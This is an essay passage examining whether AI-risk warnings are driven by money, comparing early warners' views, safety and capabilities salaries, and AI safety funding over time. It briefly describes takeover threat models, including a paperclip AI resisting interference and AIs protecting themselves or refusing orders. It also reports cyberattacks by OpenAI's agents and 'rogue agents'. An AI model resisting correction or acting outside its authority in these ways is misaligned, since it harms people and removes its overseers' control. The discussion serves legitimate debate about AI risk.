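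He was much gloomier in his 2008 chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since an indifferent one could find another use for the atoms in their bodies. He also thought that researchers would have to start on the problem well before anyone could build such an AI. He was claiming that the problem was urgent, and he came close to claiming that an AI built without special care would be likely to destroy people.

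In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the academic philosopher Nick Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence in a long list of dangers. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of disaster from all these dangers together below 25%. In a paper the following year, he introduced a now famous thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The example shows how a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

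Several other authors wrote conditional arguments while earning their living in other ways. Steve Omohundro, who ran a small AI company, argued in 2008 that almost any AI with a goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented it. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis that year was mainly about how to define and measure machine intelligence, but he also warned that an intelligence far beyond the human level would be a source of enormous power, with consequences that are hard to imagine. He co-founded DeepMind two years later, so he is another company founder whose concern came first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence unless something stopped it. He counted human extinction among the possible results, along with very large benefits.

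Bostrom made the strongest claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligent machine without careful preparation. By then he had spent nine years directing Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded to study such threats. Burden et al. think the book's publicity may have contributed to the growth in funding that followed, in which case the funding was partly a result of the concern.

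The relationship between these authors' jobs and their claims is a slight problem for the chronology reply. Turing, Wiener and Chalmers had university posts in other subjects and said only that a catastrophe was possible. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked for organisations concerned with the danger, and they eventually made stronger claims. A critic could argue that the incentive was already at work on a small scale before the large grants. But the most alarmed people are also the most likely to found such organisations, and Joy, who did not work for one, sounded as urgent as anyone. About ten authors are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

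The bigger difficulty is that the early texts contain few numbers. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, but he was thinking of a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected sometime between 2003 and 2015, and he saw AI as the way to prevent it. None of the texts above seems to give its author's own probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. Without an early figure to compare with the 50% that some people give today, the chronology reply can show that the worry is old but not that it was always this strong.

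### Choosing the texts in hindsight

Anyone who compiles a list of early warnings about AI already knows that AI became important. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran SIAI, published *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, starting with an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. One reader complained that this was a "cherry picked set" that ignored the many qualified people who doubted the idea. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where his timeline stopped, the reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular.

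The reader was probably right. A computer scientist who thought the idea silly in 1975 would have written about something else and left no record of his opinion. The astronomer Martin Rees was one sceptic who did leave a record, though his book *Our Final Century* was itself about threats to humanity. Burden et al. quote him placing Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Rees compared belief in a coming singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast to understand, to belief in the Rapture.

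Selection can happen within a single text too. Muehlhauser quotes Turing's prediction that machines would take control, but leaves out the words "for the sake of argument" and the end of the sentence, which refers to Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. Oxford University Press's article *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* treats that reference as a sign that Turing was making fun of the alarmists. That reading is debatable, since his reasoning up to that point is quite straightforward. But the article also reports that in the same year Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", which is hard to reconcile with a high estimate of the danger.

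According to the same article, newspapers in the late 1940s and early 1950s told readers that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products". So frightening stories about computers had an audience long before AI safety grants existed.

In hindsight, it is easy to list people who warned of a danger early, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 200 writers on the future each pick three dangers at random from the same list of 30. About 20 writers will then have picked each danger. If one of the 30 later attracts a lot of money, its defenders can name about 20 people who worried about it without being paid to. Nanotechnology had such people too, including Joy, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, who started an institute in the late 1980s to prepare for it. If nanotechnology had become the well-funded cause, its defenders could now cite Joy's essay as evidence that the fear came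 before the money.

The early warners also read one another, so their number overstates how many people reached the conclusion independently. Vinge drew on Good, and Joy took much of his case from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Musk had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the danger in a 2004 book, may be the best candidate for an independent judgement. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a MIRI blog post that says his analysis seems independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His concern was also rather different from theirs. He worried that machines might become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species".

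None of this undermines step 3 of the chronology reply, because that step requires only that some people held the belief without being paid for it. Ten hand-picked cases can show that as well as ten random ones. But hindsight does undermine the further conclusion, which readers may draw from a long list of names, that the danger must be serious because so many disinterested people saw it coming.

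### Early authors who wanted AI sooner

Several early authors wanted people to build superintelligence quickly. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by asserting that human survival depended on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but that humanity had little choice except to rush ahead because it would need them against dangers such as a deadly virus or an asteroid.

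In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks, particularly those from nanotechnology. In the paperclip paper, he similarly concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

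Yudkowsky was in more of a hurry to see superhuman intelligence built. In 1999 he wrote that he could not be choosy about what kind arrived, because humanity would probably destroy itself without it. SIAI's official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself. He later changed his mind about much of this and regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete.

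These texts can't show that today's belief is an old one that has survived unchanged. A person who said in 2002 that AI is dangerous but worth having early, and who says in 2026 that companies must slow down, has changed their view of what to do, and perhaps of how large the risk is compared with other risks. There could be good reasons for the change, but it happened while the money was arriving, so the dates don't rule out money as a cause of the change.

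On the other hand, enthusiasts who admit a danger are more credible than people who disliked the technology from the start. Bostrom and Good had no obvious reason to invent a drawback to something they hoped to see. SIAI is a less clear case because the danger was already part of its appeal to donors, whom it asked to fund a safe AI before someone else built an unsafe one.

### The machines they had in mind

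Many of the authors were also imagining a different kind of machine from today's language models. According to Burden et al., people who worked on AI risk in the 2000s usually thought of an advanced AI as a perfectly rational agent that would choose whatever action best served a fixed goal. The paperclip story depends on this assumption. From 2012, researchers made rapid progress with deep learning, in which a program learns from large numbers of examples, and later with language models, which learn by predicting text. No one writes a goal such as "make paperclips" into a language model. Burden et al. add that intelligence may not require fixed goals, since people are intelligent and often act against their own aims.

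If an AI researcher's risk estimate stayed at 50% while the kind of machine she expected changed, her early warnings no longer support that estimate. Similarly, a homeowner who said in 2005 that his roof would leak because the slates were old can't cite that prediction after replacing them with metal. He may still expect a leak for a new reason, such as a badly fitted chimney. The researcher's estimate now has to rest on evidence about current systems, and most of that evidence became available after the large grants began.

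Some of the older arguments depend less on the type of machine. Omohundro's point about self-protection applies to any system that persistently pursues goals, however it acquired them. Whether a particular AI does so has to be tested by experiment. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of deep learning.

Wiener's warning has held up best. He worried that people would give learning machines a purpose that only resembled what they wanted, and then be too slow to intervene. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September 2026 are much closer to this than to the thought experiment in which an AI turns the planet into a paperclip factory. Wiener had a professor's salary and no stake in AI safety, so the charge that incentives drive such warnings doesn't apply to him. But he never said how likely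 a catastrophe was, so a critic who puts the risk at 5% could agree with everything he wrote.

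## The case from forgone pay: what safety and capabilities researchers earn

A researcher who first heard about AI risk in 2022 can't claim that her concern came before the money, but she can point out that most of the money is in capabilities work. If she knows how to train large AI models, a company will probably pay her more to improve their capabilities than a nonprofit will pay her to make them safe.

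### How the argument developed

The argument grew out of replies to a jibe by the journalist Dylan Matthews. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he wrote in Vox that people with computer science degrees had talked one another into thinking their own subject was the one that would save the world. Carey (2015) complained in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that critics dismissed people who worried about AI as ignorant if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were.

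Later that year Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, answered that the early worriers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across several fields. He had been studying genetics and economics himself. He also thought the belief was too depressing to be attractive, since most early believers saw no clear way to solve the problem and didn't feel qualified to try. Neither writer mentioned pay, but a commenter on Wiblin's post argued that the money in computer science was in companies, so students who wanted a profitable way to save the world should have preferred "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

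Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, made roughly this argument in February 2017. He had asked people on social media to tell him anonymously what they would change about effective altruism, and he posted the answers on the movement's forum. One respondent found it "convenient" that a movement popular with Silicon Valley professionals saw computers as one of humanity's biggest problems, and that people could supposedly help by taking comfortable Silicon Valley jobs and giving some of the money to AI risk groups. Bensinger replied that if people in AI wanted to believe their current work was the best way to improve the world, AI risk was "the worst way imaginable" to reach that conclusion. Most work in AI makes the systems more capable, so anyone who fears those systems has a reason to stop doing it.

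Suppose a machine-learning researcher tends, without noticing, to believe whatever pays best. If she believes AI is safe, she can take the highest offer with a clear conscience. If she believes it is dangerous, she has to turn the offer down or accept it and feel uneasy. Motivated reasoning should therefore push her towards thinking AI is safe. So a critic who thinks pay distorts judgement should expect researchers with these skills to underestimate the risk, which is the opposite of the bias alleged in the incentive charge.

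The argument's weakness is that she has a third option, which is to believe that AI is very dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it before careless people do. She can earn as much with that belief as she could if she thought AI was safe, and she can also feel that she is protecting the world. One commenter came close to this objection in 2017, telling Bensinger that the worriers' actual strategies looked like attempts to make AI work without backfiring. Bensinger had written that speeding up AI was very unlikely to be a good response to the risk. But Anthropic's leaders have long defended their company by arguing roughly that careful people should build AI first, and the company now employs thousands of people.

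Barnett, the Mechanize founder, used the same possibility to defend himself. He wrote on the forum that if money had been driving his reasoning, he could have started a company that had a safety brand but did capabilities research, like many that already existed. That may be unfair to the companies he had in mind. But that possibility means the forgone-pay reply works only for people whose worry has kept them out of the best-paid jobs, and we need actual salaries to identify them.

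### What AI companies pay

Some of the clearest figures come from OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has to file accounts. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) that about £87.3 million of this was wages and £168 million was share awards. That is roughly £790,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares per person, or about $3 million in total. The average had more than doubled in a year.

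An average over so few people can mislead. If ten star researchers received £12 million each, the other hundred would have averaged about £1.35 million. That would still be a very large sum, but a better guide to what an ordinary engineer gives up by leaving.

Anthropic's figures cover many more people. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost at $107,000 per worker per month, equivalent to nearly $1.3 million a year. Dividing the quarter's $1.7 billion bill by the roughly 5,300 people who worked there on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), gives the same result. The company was probably smaller earlier in the quarter, so the true average was probably a little higher.

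The $1.3 million is a cost per employee, so it can't be read as a typical research salary. A company's personnel bill normally includes payroll taxes and benefits on top of salaries, and it counts share awards at an accounting value that may turn out to be far too high or too low. It also covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The figure does show how much the company is prepared to spend to have the people it wants.

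Many employees have already sold shares in private AI companies for cash, though such shares can be hard to sell and someone might reasonably doubt that they are worth what the accounts suggest. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. An engineer who left either company before then may have missed a sale that would have paid for a house.

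### Safety researchers inside the companies

Employees of these same companies do much of the field's safety research, and Anthropic's average includes its safety teams.

A commenter in the forum thread on the Mechanize essay gave pay figures for OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies whether the company's models could cause severe harm. The commenter said a researcher there started on a salary of $310,000 to $460,000 and probably got about another $500,000 in equity. The equity figure was a guess, but nothing suggests that companies give safety staff a different kind of equity from other employees.

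The forgone-pay reply is therefore weak for this group. A safety researcher at OpenAI would not obviously earn more on a capabilities team. She may be sincere, and she may have made other sacrifices, such as passing up more interesting work, but she can't cite her salary as evidence of her sincerity.

Her shares also give her a stake in the company's success, so acting on a belief that its next model was too dangerous to release could cost her a lot of money. That would tend to make her too relaxed about her own employer, the opposite of what the incentive charge alleges. It is less clear whether she would gain or lose from warning about AI in general, because a warning about the whole industry might lower the company's share price or might help the company against its rivals.

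### What nonprofits pay

METR, which has no shares to offer its staff, is a useful comparison because it hires people with similar skills. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces METR's tax filing for 2024, which lists pay for eleven staff and officers. They earned between about $145,000 and $268,000, including what some of them received from a related organisation but excluding benefits.

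METR seems to be offering more now. The commenter who described OpenAI's salaries also reported that METR's range for a senior researcher or engineer went up to $450,000, almost the same as the top of the range for OpenAI's Preparedness team. If both figures are right, a senior researcher who chooses METR over OpenAI may give up little or no salary, and nearly all of what she gives up is equity.

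The forgone-pay reply is usually about a smaller salary, which people feel every month. Forgone equity is a less certain loss. It may be worth millions if the company does well, but someone who turned it down when AI stocks were falling might have expected much less. The size of her sacrifice depends on what she thought the shares were worth when she decided, so a later rise in their price can make it look larger than it felt.

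METR is not typical of all safety groups. Ryan Kidd works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. To help MATS review its own salaries, he collected pay figures from the tax filings of many AI safety and effective altruist organisations. In *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, he put the most common level of pay in 2023 at about $178,000. He described staff in general as "highly compensated", but found that similar organisations, such as the safety nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR AI, could pay very different amounts for equivalent roles.

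Kidd's figures probably overstate ordinary pay. American nonprofits have to disclose the pay of their officers and of certain employees who earn more than $100,000, so many junior staff don't appear in his data. Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians, because the disclosed salaries followed a familiar statistical curve. But those salaries can't show how many lower-paid staff are missing. If a group had three well-paid managers and twenty assistants on $70,000, only the managers would appear in its filings.

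Universities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can't offer shares in an AI company either. A newcomer on a training stipend from a programme like MATS may give up a good salary for a few months, but she may also be doing so to get a much better-paid job later, possibly at one of the companies, so her low pay during those months is weak evidence about her motives. Trainee barristers and junior doctors also accept several years of low pay, and people don't conclude from this that money doesn't matter to them.

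### What MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares

The commenter who turned the accusation of motivated reasoning against MIRI said it paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. These figures are right for 2024, when MIRI reported paying Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614 before benefits, according to the tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

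Yudkowsky's large salary is recent. MIRI paid him $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, then tripled his pay to $573,477 in 2023. Soares's pay rose less that year, from $166,575 to $206,615. MIRI had already paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902 in 2021.

The filings give no reason for the increase. One person in the forum thread believed a donor had asked for it so that Yudkowsky would be rich enough to announce that AI was not a big danger and shut MIRI down if he ever came to think so. The commenter withdrew this after Yudkowsky explained that someone had given him cryptocurrency directly, separate from his salary. He understood that the gift was partly meant to leave him freer to speak his mind or change it. Such a gift makes him less dependent on his MIRI salary, but how much less depends on the amount, which he did not say.

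The critic assumed that both men's pay depended on continued donations, but in 2024 MIRI received only $595,907 in contributions, slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary alone. It spent about $6.5 million that year, mostly from savings. It had received almost $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, and MIRI (2024) reported in an end-of-year update that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

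So in the short run his salary did not depend on frightening new donors. But MIRI lost almost $5 million in 2024 and ended the year with about $15.2 million in net assets, enough to last about three years at that rate. Its staff presumably know that it will need donors again before long.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had changed MIRI's public mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI quickly, that making such an AI safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety work would probably not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. Both changes put his income at risk, particularly the first. But he became more worried each time, so neither change shows what would happen if he became much less worried, which is what the critic had asked.

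People disagree about whether Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 elsewhere. Barnett, who has reason to be unsympathetic, guessed that Yudkowsky could find such a job outside AI risk with even a moderate search. Another commenter thought his market value as a writer was well above his salary. The original critic thought that experience at MIRI hardly transferred to other work. If the critic is right, Yudkowsky has given up no pay by staying in recent years and has a good deal to lose.

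It is easier to show that Soares gave up pay. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, which paid him $70,000 as executive director in 2016. He almost certainly could have earned more at Google. Even his present salary is below the bottom of the range the commenter gave for OpenAI's Preparedness team, though OpenAI might not hire him for that job.

### Who has a better offer

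A senior machine-learning engineer working on safety could usually earn more in another job. Another participant in the thread argued that people forgo pay only if they have a good chance of getting a comparable job at an AI company or a very senior one elsewhere. Safety groups also employ philosophers, policy analysts, event organisers and communications staff, most of whom don't have that chance.

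This is a problem for the field's early defenders. Wiblin answered Matthews by saying that the first people to worry about AI risk were not mainly computer scientists. Bensinger made the same point in 2017, adding that the number of physicists had surprised him. This is a good answer to the suspicion that programmers are promoting programming, but it also means that fewer of the worriers had a lucrative AI job to turn down. Bensinger used both this argument and the one from forgone pay in the same comment, though they largely apply to different people.

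Physicists and mathematicians may be an exception, since many of them could retrain in machine learning or go into finance. Some people without technical skills also have good offers, because AI companies hire lawyers and policy staff. But safety nonprofits can pay them well too. In 2024 a member of METR's policy staff received about $252,000 in total from METR and a related organisation, roughly as much as the people who ran METR. A policy analyst on that salary might well earn less in any other job they could realistically get.

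For some people, the right comparison is with pay in other good causes. An idealistic graduate with no interest in programming might be choosing between a job in AI safety and a lower-paid one at a malaria charity or an animal welfare group. One forum participant argued that the real difference in earning power was between people with strong views on AI, in either direction, and people with strong views on malaria or factory farming. In another discussion, someone who had gone into preventing biological disasters listed higher salaries among the incentives to work on AI instead of other causes.

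Low pay used to be a more serious obstacle. One of Bensinger's respondents in 2017 was deeply involved in effective altruism but expected never to work for one of its organisations, because they wanted to have children and could not do so on $50,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area. A safety group that pays $178,000 makes that choice much easier. Since then, the pay people give up to work on safety has probably shrunk for those with ordinary alternatives, but it has grown enormously for the few whom AI companies most want to hire.

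### A gap that opened after 2014

Pay for the best AI researchers had already risen sharply by 2016. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI, then a nonprofit in its first year, paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million. OpenAI also paid Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, more than $800,000 for part of the year. Salaries and benefits accounted for more than $7 million of the $11 million that OpenAI spent. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $122,490 in the same year. Both organisations were nonprofits that talked about the dangers of AI, so being a nonprofit did not guarantee low pay.

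Before 2014, people who chose to work on AI safety had much less pay to give up. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and deep learning was only just taking off. A programmer who joined SIAI, which paid modestly, gave up an ordinary software salary rather than several million dollars in shares. That could still be a real sacrifice, but teachers and charity workers often make one of similar size.

The two replies therefore cover mostly different people. Someone who started warning about AI in 2003 did so before the field had much money, but may never have had a very lucrative alternative. Someone who left a leading company for a nonprofit in 2025 may have given up a fortune, but she formed her views, or at least acted on them, when the field already had hundreds of millions of dollars. A few people were both early and poorly paid, including Yudkowsky for many years. Defenders sometimes present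 the replies together as if this were true of the whole field, but that can't be assumed.

### Three people over four years

We can calculate the opportunity cost for three hypothetical people over four years. This period is useful because companies often hand over share awards in instalments over four years.

Suppose an AI company pays an engineer $400,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares each year, and she leaves for a nonprofit that pays $250,000. A safety researcher at the same company earns the same $900,000 as the engineers around her. A philosophy graduate earns $120,000 at an AI policy institute, and the best job he could get outside the field would pay $70,000. The salaries for the engineer and the safety researcher are in line with those reported for OpenAI and METR, and the share figure is in line with the commenter's guess about equity, treated here as a yearly amount. The philosophy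 graduate's figures are assumptions.

| Person | Pay each year | Best alternative each year | Given up over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who moved to a nonprofit | $250,000 | $900,000 | $2.6 million |
| Safety researcher at a company | $900,000 | $900,000 | Nothing |
| Philosophy graduate at a policy institute | $120,000 | $70,000 | Nothing; gains $200,000 |

The amount the engineer gives up depends heavily on the value of the shares. If they double in value, she has given up $4.6 million, and if they become worthless, she has given up only the $600,000 difference in salary. If she is senior enough for the nonprofit to pay her $450,000, she gains $50,000 a year in salary. Her four-year sacrifice is then $1.8 million if the shares hold their value, and nothing if they become worthless.

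Her forgone pay also depends on whether she could have had the higher-paying job. An engineer who has just resigned from the company clearly could have stayed. One who has only ever worked at nonprofits may say that she could earn $900,000 at an AI company, but people tend to overestimate their chances in interviews they have never taken. If her chance of getting the job was one in four, and she would otherwise have earned about what the nonprofit pays her, her expected sacrifice is a quarter of $2.6 million, or $650,000.

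The philosophy graduate's result could also change. If an AI company would hire him for its policy team at $300,000, he is giving up $720,000 over the four years and belongs in the same category as the engineer. His degree and his nonprofit job aren't enough to show whether he is forgoing pay.

The incentive charge, though, is about what would happen to people's pay if they changed their minds. Suppose all three now put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and new evidence persuades them it is one in a thousand. The engineer can go back to the company and more than triple her income. The safety researcher can ask to join a capabilities team, probably at about the same pay. Only the philosophy graduate would lose money, because he would probably have to leave the institute and look for a job at $70,000.

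## How much money the early warners had, and what came later

Hardly anyone who warned about AI before 2014 was in the philosophy graduate's position, because there were almost no institutes to employ them. But a few people lived on donations to organisations concerned with advanced AI, and defenders of the chronology reply tend to forget them. The tax returns SIAI had to file show roughly how much money it had.

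### SIAI's first donors

Yudkowsky founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took no donations from the public for more than eight months, so its founders presumably covered its expenses. In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001) announced that it had become a tax-exempt charity and would accept donations by cheque, credit card and PayPal.

SIAI was then trying to build advanced AI itself, so its need for donations gave Yudkowsky a reason to say that such an AI was possible and would be wonderful, but not that his own project might kill everyone.

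SIAI stayed very small for years. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin to supporters, its executive director, Emerson (2004), was running a fundraising challenge and listing recent donors. The best account of its finances is *SIAI—An Examination* by Brandon Reinhart (2011), a reader of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Reinhart went through the filings for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to donate. He found that SIAI had paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005, and that it began 2006 with about $95,000. He decided to donate and admitted that he could not hide his approval, so his praise for SIAI's efficiency calls for some caution. The amounts, however, come from tax returns.

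SIAI's finances changed when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, took an interest. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he offered in December 2005 to match other people's donations up to $100,000. The drive reached that limit two months later, so it brought in about $200,000, roughly twice what SIAI had held at the start of the year. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. Reinhart had expected to find many small donors and was surprised by how much SIAI relied on a few large ones.

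By 2009 SIAI's gross receipts were $631,794. Two former employees stole $118,803 that year, nearly a fifth of what came in. Even in 2011 SIAI was seeking small sums. In a comment under Reinhart's post, someone who worked on its fundraising urged readers to help its Facebook donation page pass $10,000, which was $394 away.

### What SIAI paid its staff

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011. Karnofsky (2011) recorded that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few people also got $1,500 a month.

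Yudkowsky's pay looks higher in the filing for 2009, at $95,000. He told Reinhart that the payroll company had put thirteen months' salary into one tax year, so the true figure was about $88,000. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer, but that was a guess, and SIAI's one big software project, a new programming language, had been cancelled in 2003. Still, none of these salaries would have attracted a competent programmer who mainly wanted money.

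The pay of SIAI's officers rose with donations at first, jumping in 2006 when Thiel's money arrived, but it then fell steadily until 2009 even though donations kept rising. In later filings listed by ProPublica, total revenue rose from $914,898 in 2010 to $1,722,383 in 2013, while executive pay rose only from $201,200 to $221,132. If the leaders had been motivated by money, they would probably have taken more of the increase.

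SIAI's staff also passed up an easy chance to ask for more money. Karnofsky, who could recommend SIAI to donors, asked whether extra funding would let it expand. The staff told him they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a serious project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

SIAI nevertheless depended heavily on Thiel. Its staff roughly estimated that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and $250,000 of that came from him. His contribution was larger than the four full-time salaries Karnofsky listed, which totaled $226,000. If Thiel had lost interest, SIAI would have had to make large cuts or quickly find another rich donor.

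Even if the staff had to believe whatever Thiel wanted, as a critic could conclude, it is not obvious that a higher estimate of the danger would have pleased him more. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* describes him as someone who thought a technological singularity desirable.

### Oxford, and the first estimates for the whole field

The other main employer was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford in 2005. In 2014, FHI and MIRI were still doing almost all the work on AI safety. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that together they spent about $1.75 million on it that year. MIRI's expenses were about $948,000. If Farquhar counted all of them, FHI's work on AI cost about $800,000.

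He estimated that spending across the field then doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. He counted only groups explicitly trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe from superintelligent machines, and left out ordinary computer science that might turn out to help. For researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, he assumed a cost of about $300,000 each and guessed how much of their time went on safety.

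Farquhar also tried to count money when people spent it, which makes a big difference in these years. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), three times what the whole field spent that year. Farquhar assumed that researchers with FLI grants spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016 and the rest later. So a critic who counts gifts can say that serious money arrived in 2015, but counting spending puts it a year or two later.

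The choice of what to count as safety spending can matter even more. Farquhar forecast that the field would spend $10.5 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI that year was almost three times as large, at $30 million, but it went to a company that was building advanced AI as well as studying its safety. Counting the whole grant as safety funding would make the field look much richer than it was.

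### Coefficient Giving arrives

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, soon became a much larger funder of MIRI than Thiel had been. It made its first grant to MIRI, for $500,000, in August 2016. Its staff wrote that they had strong reservations about the research, but also that there was a strong chance of a renewal the next year. By February 2020 a single grant was worth $7.7 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts Coefficient's total at $15.9 million, about ten times the $1.6 million that Live Forever Club attributes to Thiel's foundation.

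Nobody at SIAI could have planned for this, and the hope of a multimillion-dollar grant would have been a very strange reason to join in 2005. Karnofsky, who ran Coefficient in 2016, had interviewed SIAI's staff in 2011 and told them that he was far from convinced they had the right team or approach. In 2012 he published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend SIAI.

By 2019 effective altruist funders were spending about $40 million a year on AI safety, and in 2022 Coefficient alone granted about $73 million. Estimates for the whole field are harder to find after that. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient's staff estimated that philanthropy for reducing climate risk was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That ratio would mean AI safety received roughly $450 million to $750 million.

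That range is very wide, and Coefficient's staff were trying to persuade other donors that the field was short of money. If that aim affected their estimate, it probably made it too low. The range is consistent with Coefficient's own 2024 commitments of $168 million. Those would be 22% to 37% of the total, and the same article describes Coefficient as holding a concentrated share of the field's funding.

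The best figures for 2025 and 2026 cover only Coefficient's own commitments. Weiss-Blatt's map has a larger total, but it mixes past gifts with forecasts.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $323,000 | The three largest gifts to SIAI |
| 2009 | $632,000 | SIAI's gross receipts |
| 2010 | $915,000 | SIAI's total revenue, including its conference |
| 2011 | $946,000 | SIAI's total revenue, including its conference |
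| 2012 | $1.6 million | SIAI's total revenue, a fifth of it from selling assets |
| 2013 | $1.7 million | MIRI's total revenue, a fifth of it from selling assets |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending on AI safety by MIRI and FHI, almost the whole field |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by the whole field, with a rough guess for companies |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Spending by the whole field, with a rough guess for companies |
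| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending on AI safety by effective altruist funders |
| 2022 | About $73 million | Coefficient's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $450–750 million | All AI safety philanthropy, worked out from the climate comparison |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient's AI safety commitments |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's forecast of its AI safety commitments |

The rows measure different things. The apparent fall in 2025, for example, arises because that figure covers one funder rather than the whole field. Most of the later figures also leave out the AI companies' own safety teams, which may have cost around $32 million in 2023 (plausible range $19 million to $54 million).

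Funding has grown so much that the choice of definition makes little difference to the conclusion. Coefficient expects to commit more on an average day in 2026 than the whole field spent in 2014. So the chronology reply is right that large funding came only after about 2014, even if one counts all the money SIAI and FHI had.

### Money from AI shares

The field's money used to come mostly from fortunes made outside AI. Thiel's came from PayPal and Facebook, Moskovitz's from Facebook and Tallinn's from Skype. MIRI also relied on cryptocurrency. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in one cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $4.4 million in another. The two gifts made up more than three-quarters of its contributions that year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists another anonymous Ethereum investor who gave at least $500,000 in 2026.

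MIRI's donations have already dropped once when its donors' wealth fell, without a comparable drop in the danger from AI. Its annual fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017 but only about $600,000 in 2019, and its staff gave lower cryptocurrency prices as one of several reasons.

The next large source of money is likely to be shares in AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* bases this forecast on Ransohoff's $370 billion estimate, which covers the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, charities would receive about $37 billion. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if share values doubled and donors gave faster.

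Just 3% of the $37 billion would give AI safety about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If the shares lost half their value, the same 3% would be worth about $550 million.

This is a projection. TNW inferred from an interview with Coefficient's chief executive that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their share values. The chief executive told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of the roughly $7 billion it has directed to all causes since 2014 came from Facebook wealth. But Moskovitz's foundation and Tallinn already hold Anthropic shares, so the field has begun to depend on AI companies even if the larger gifts are never made.

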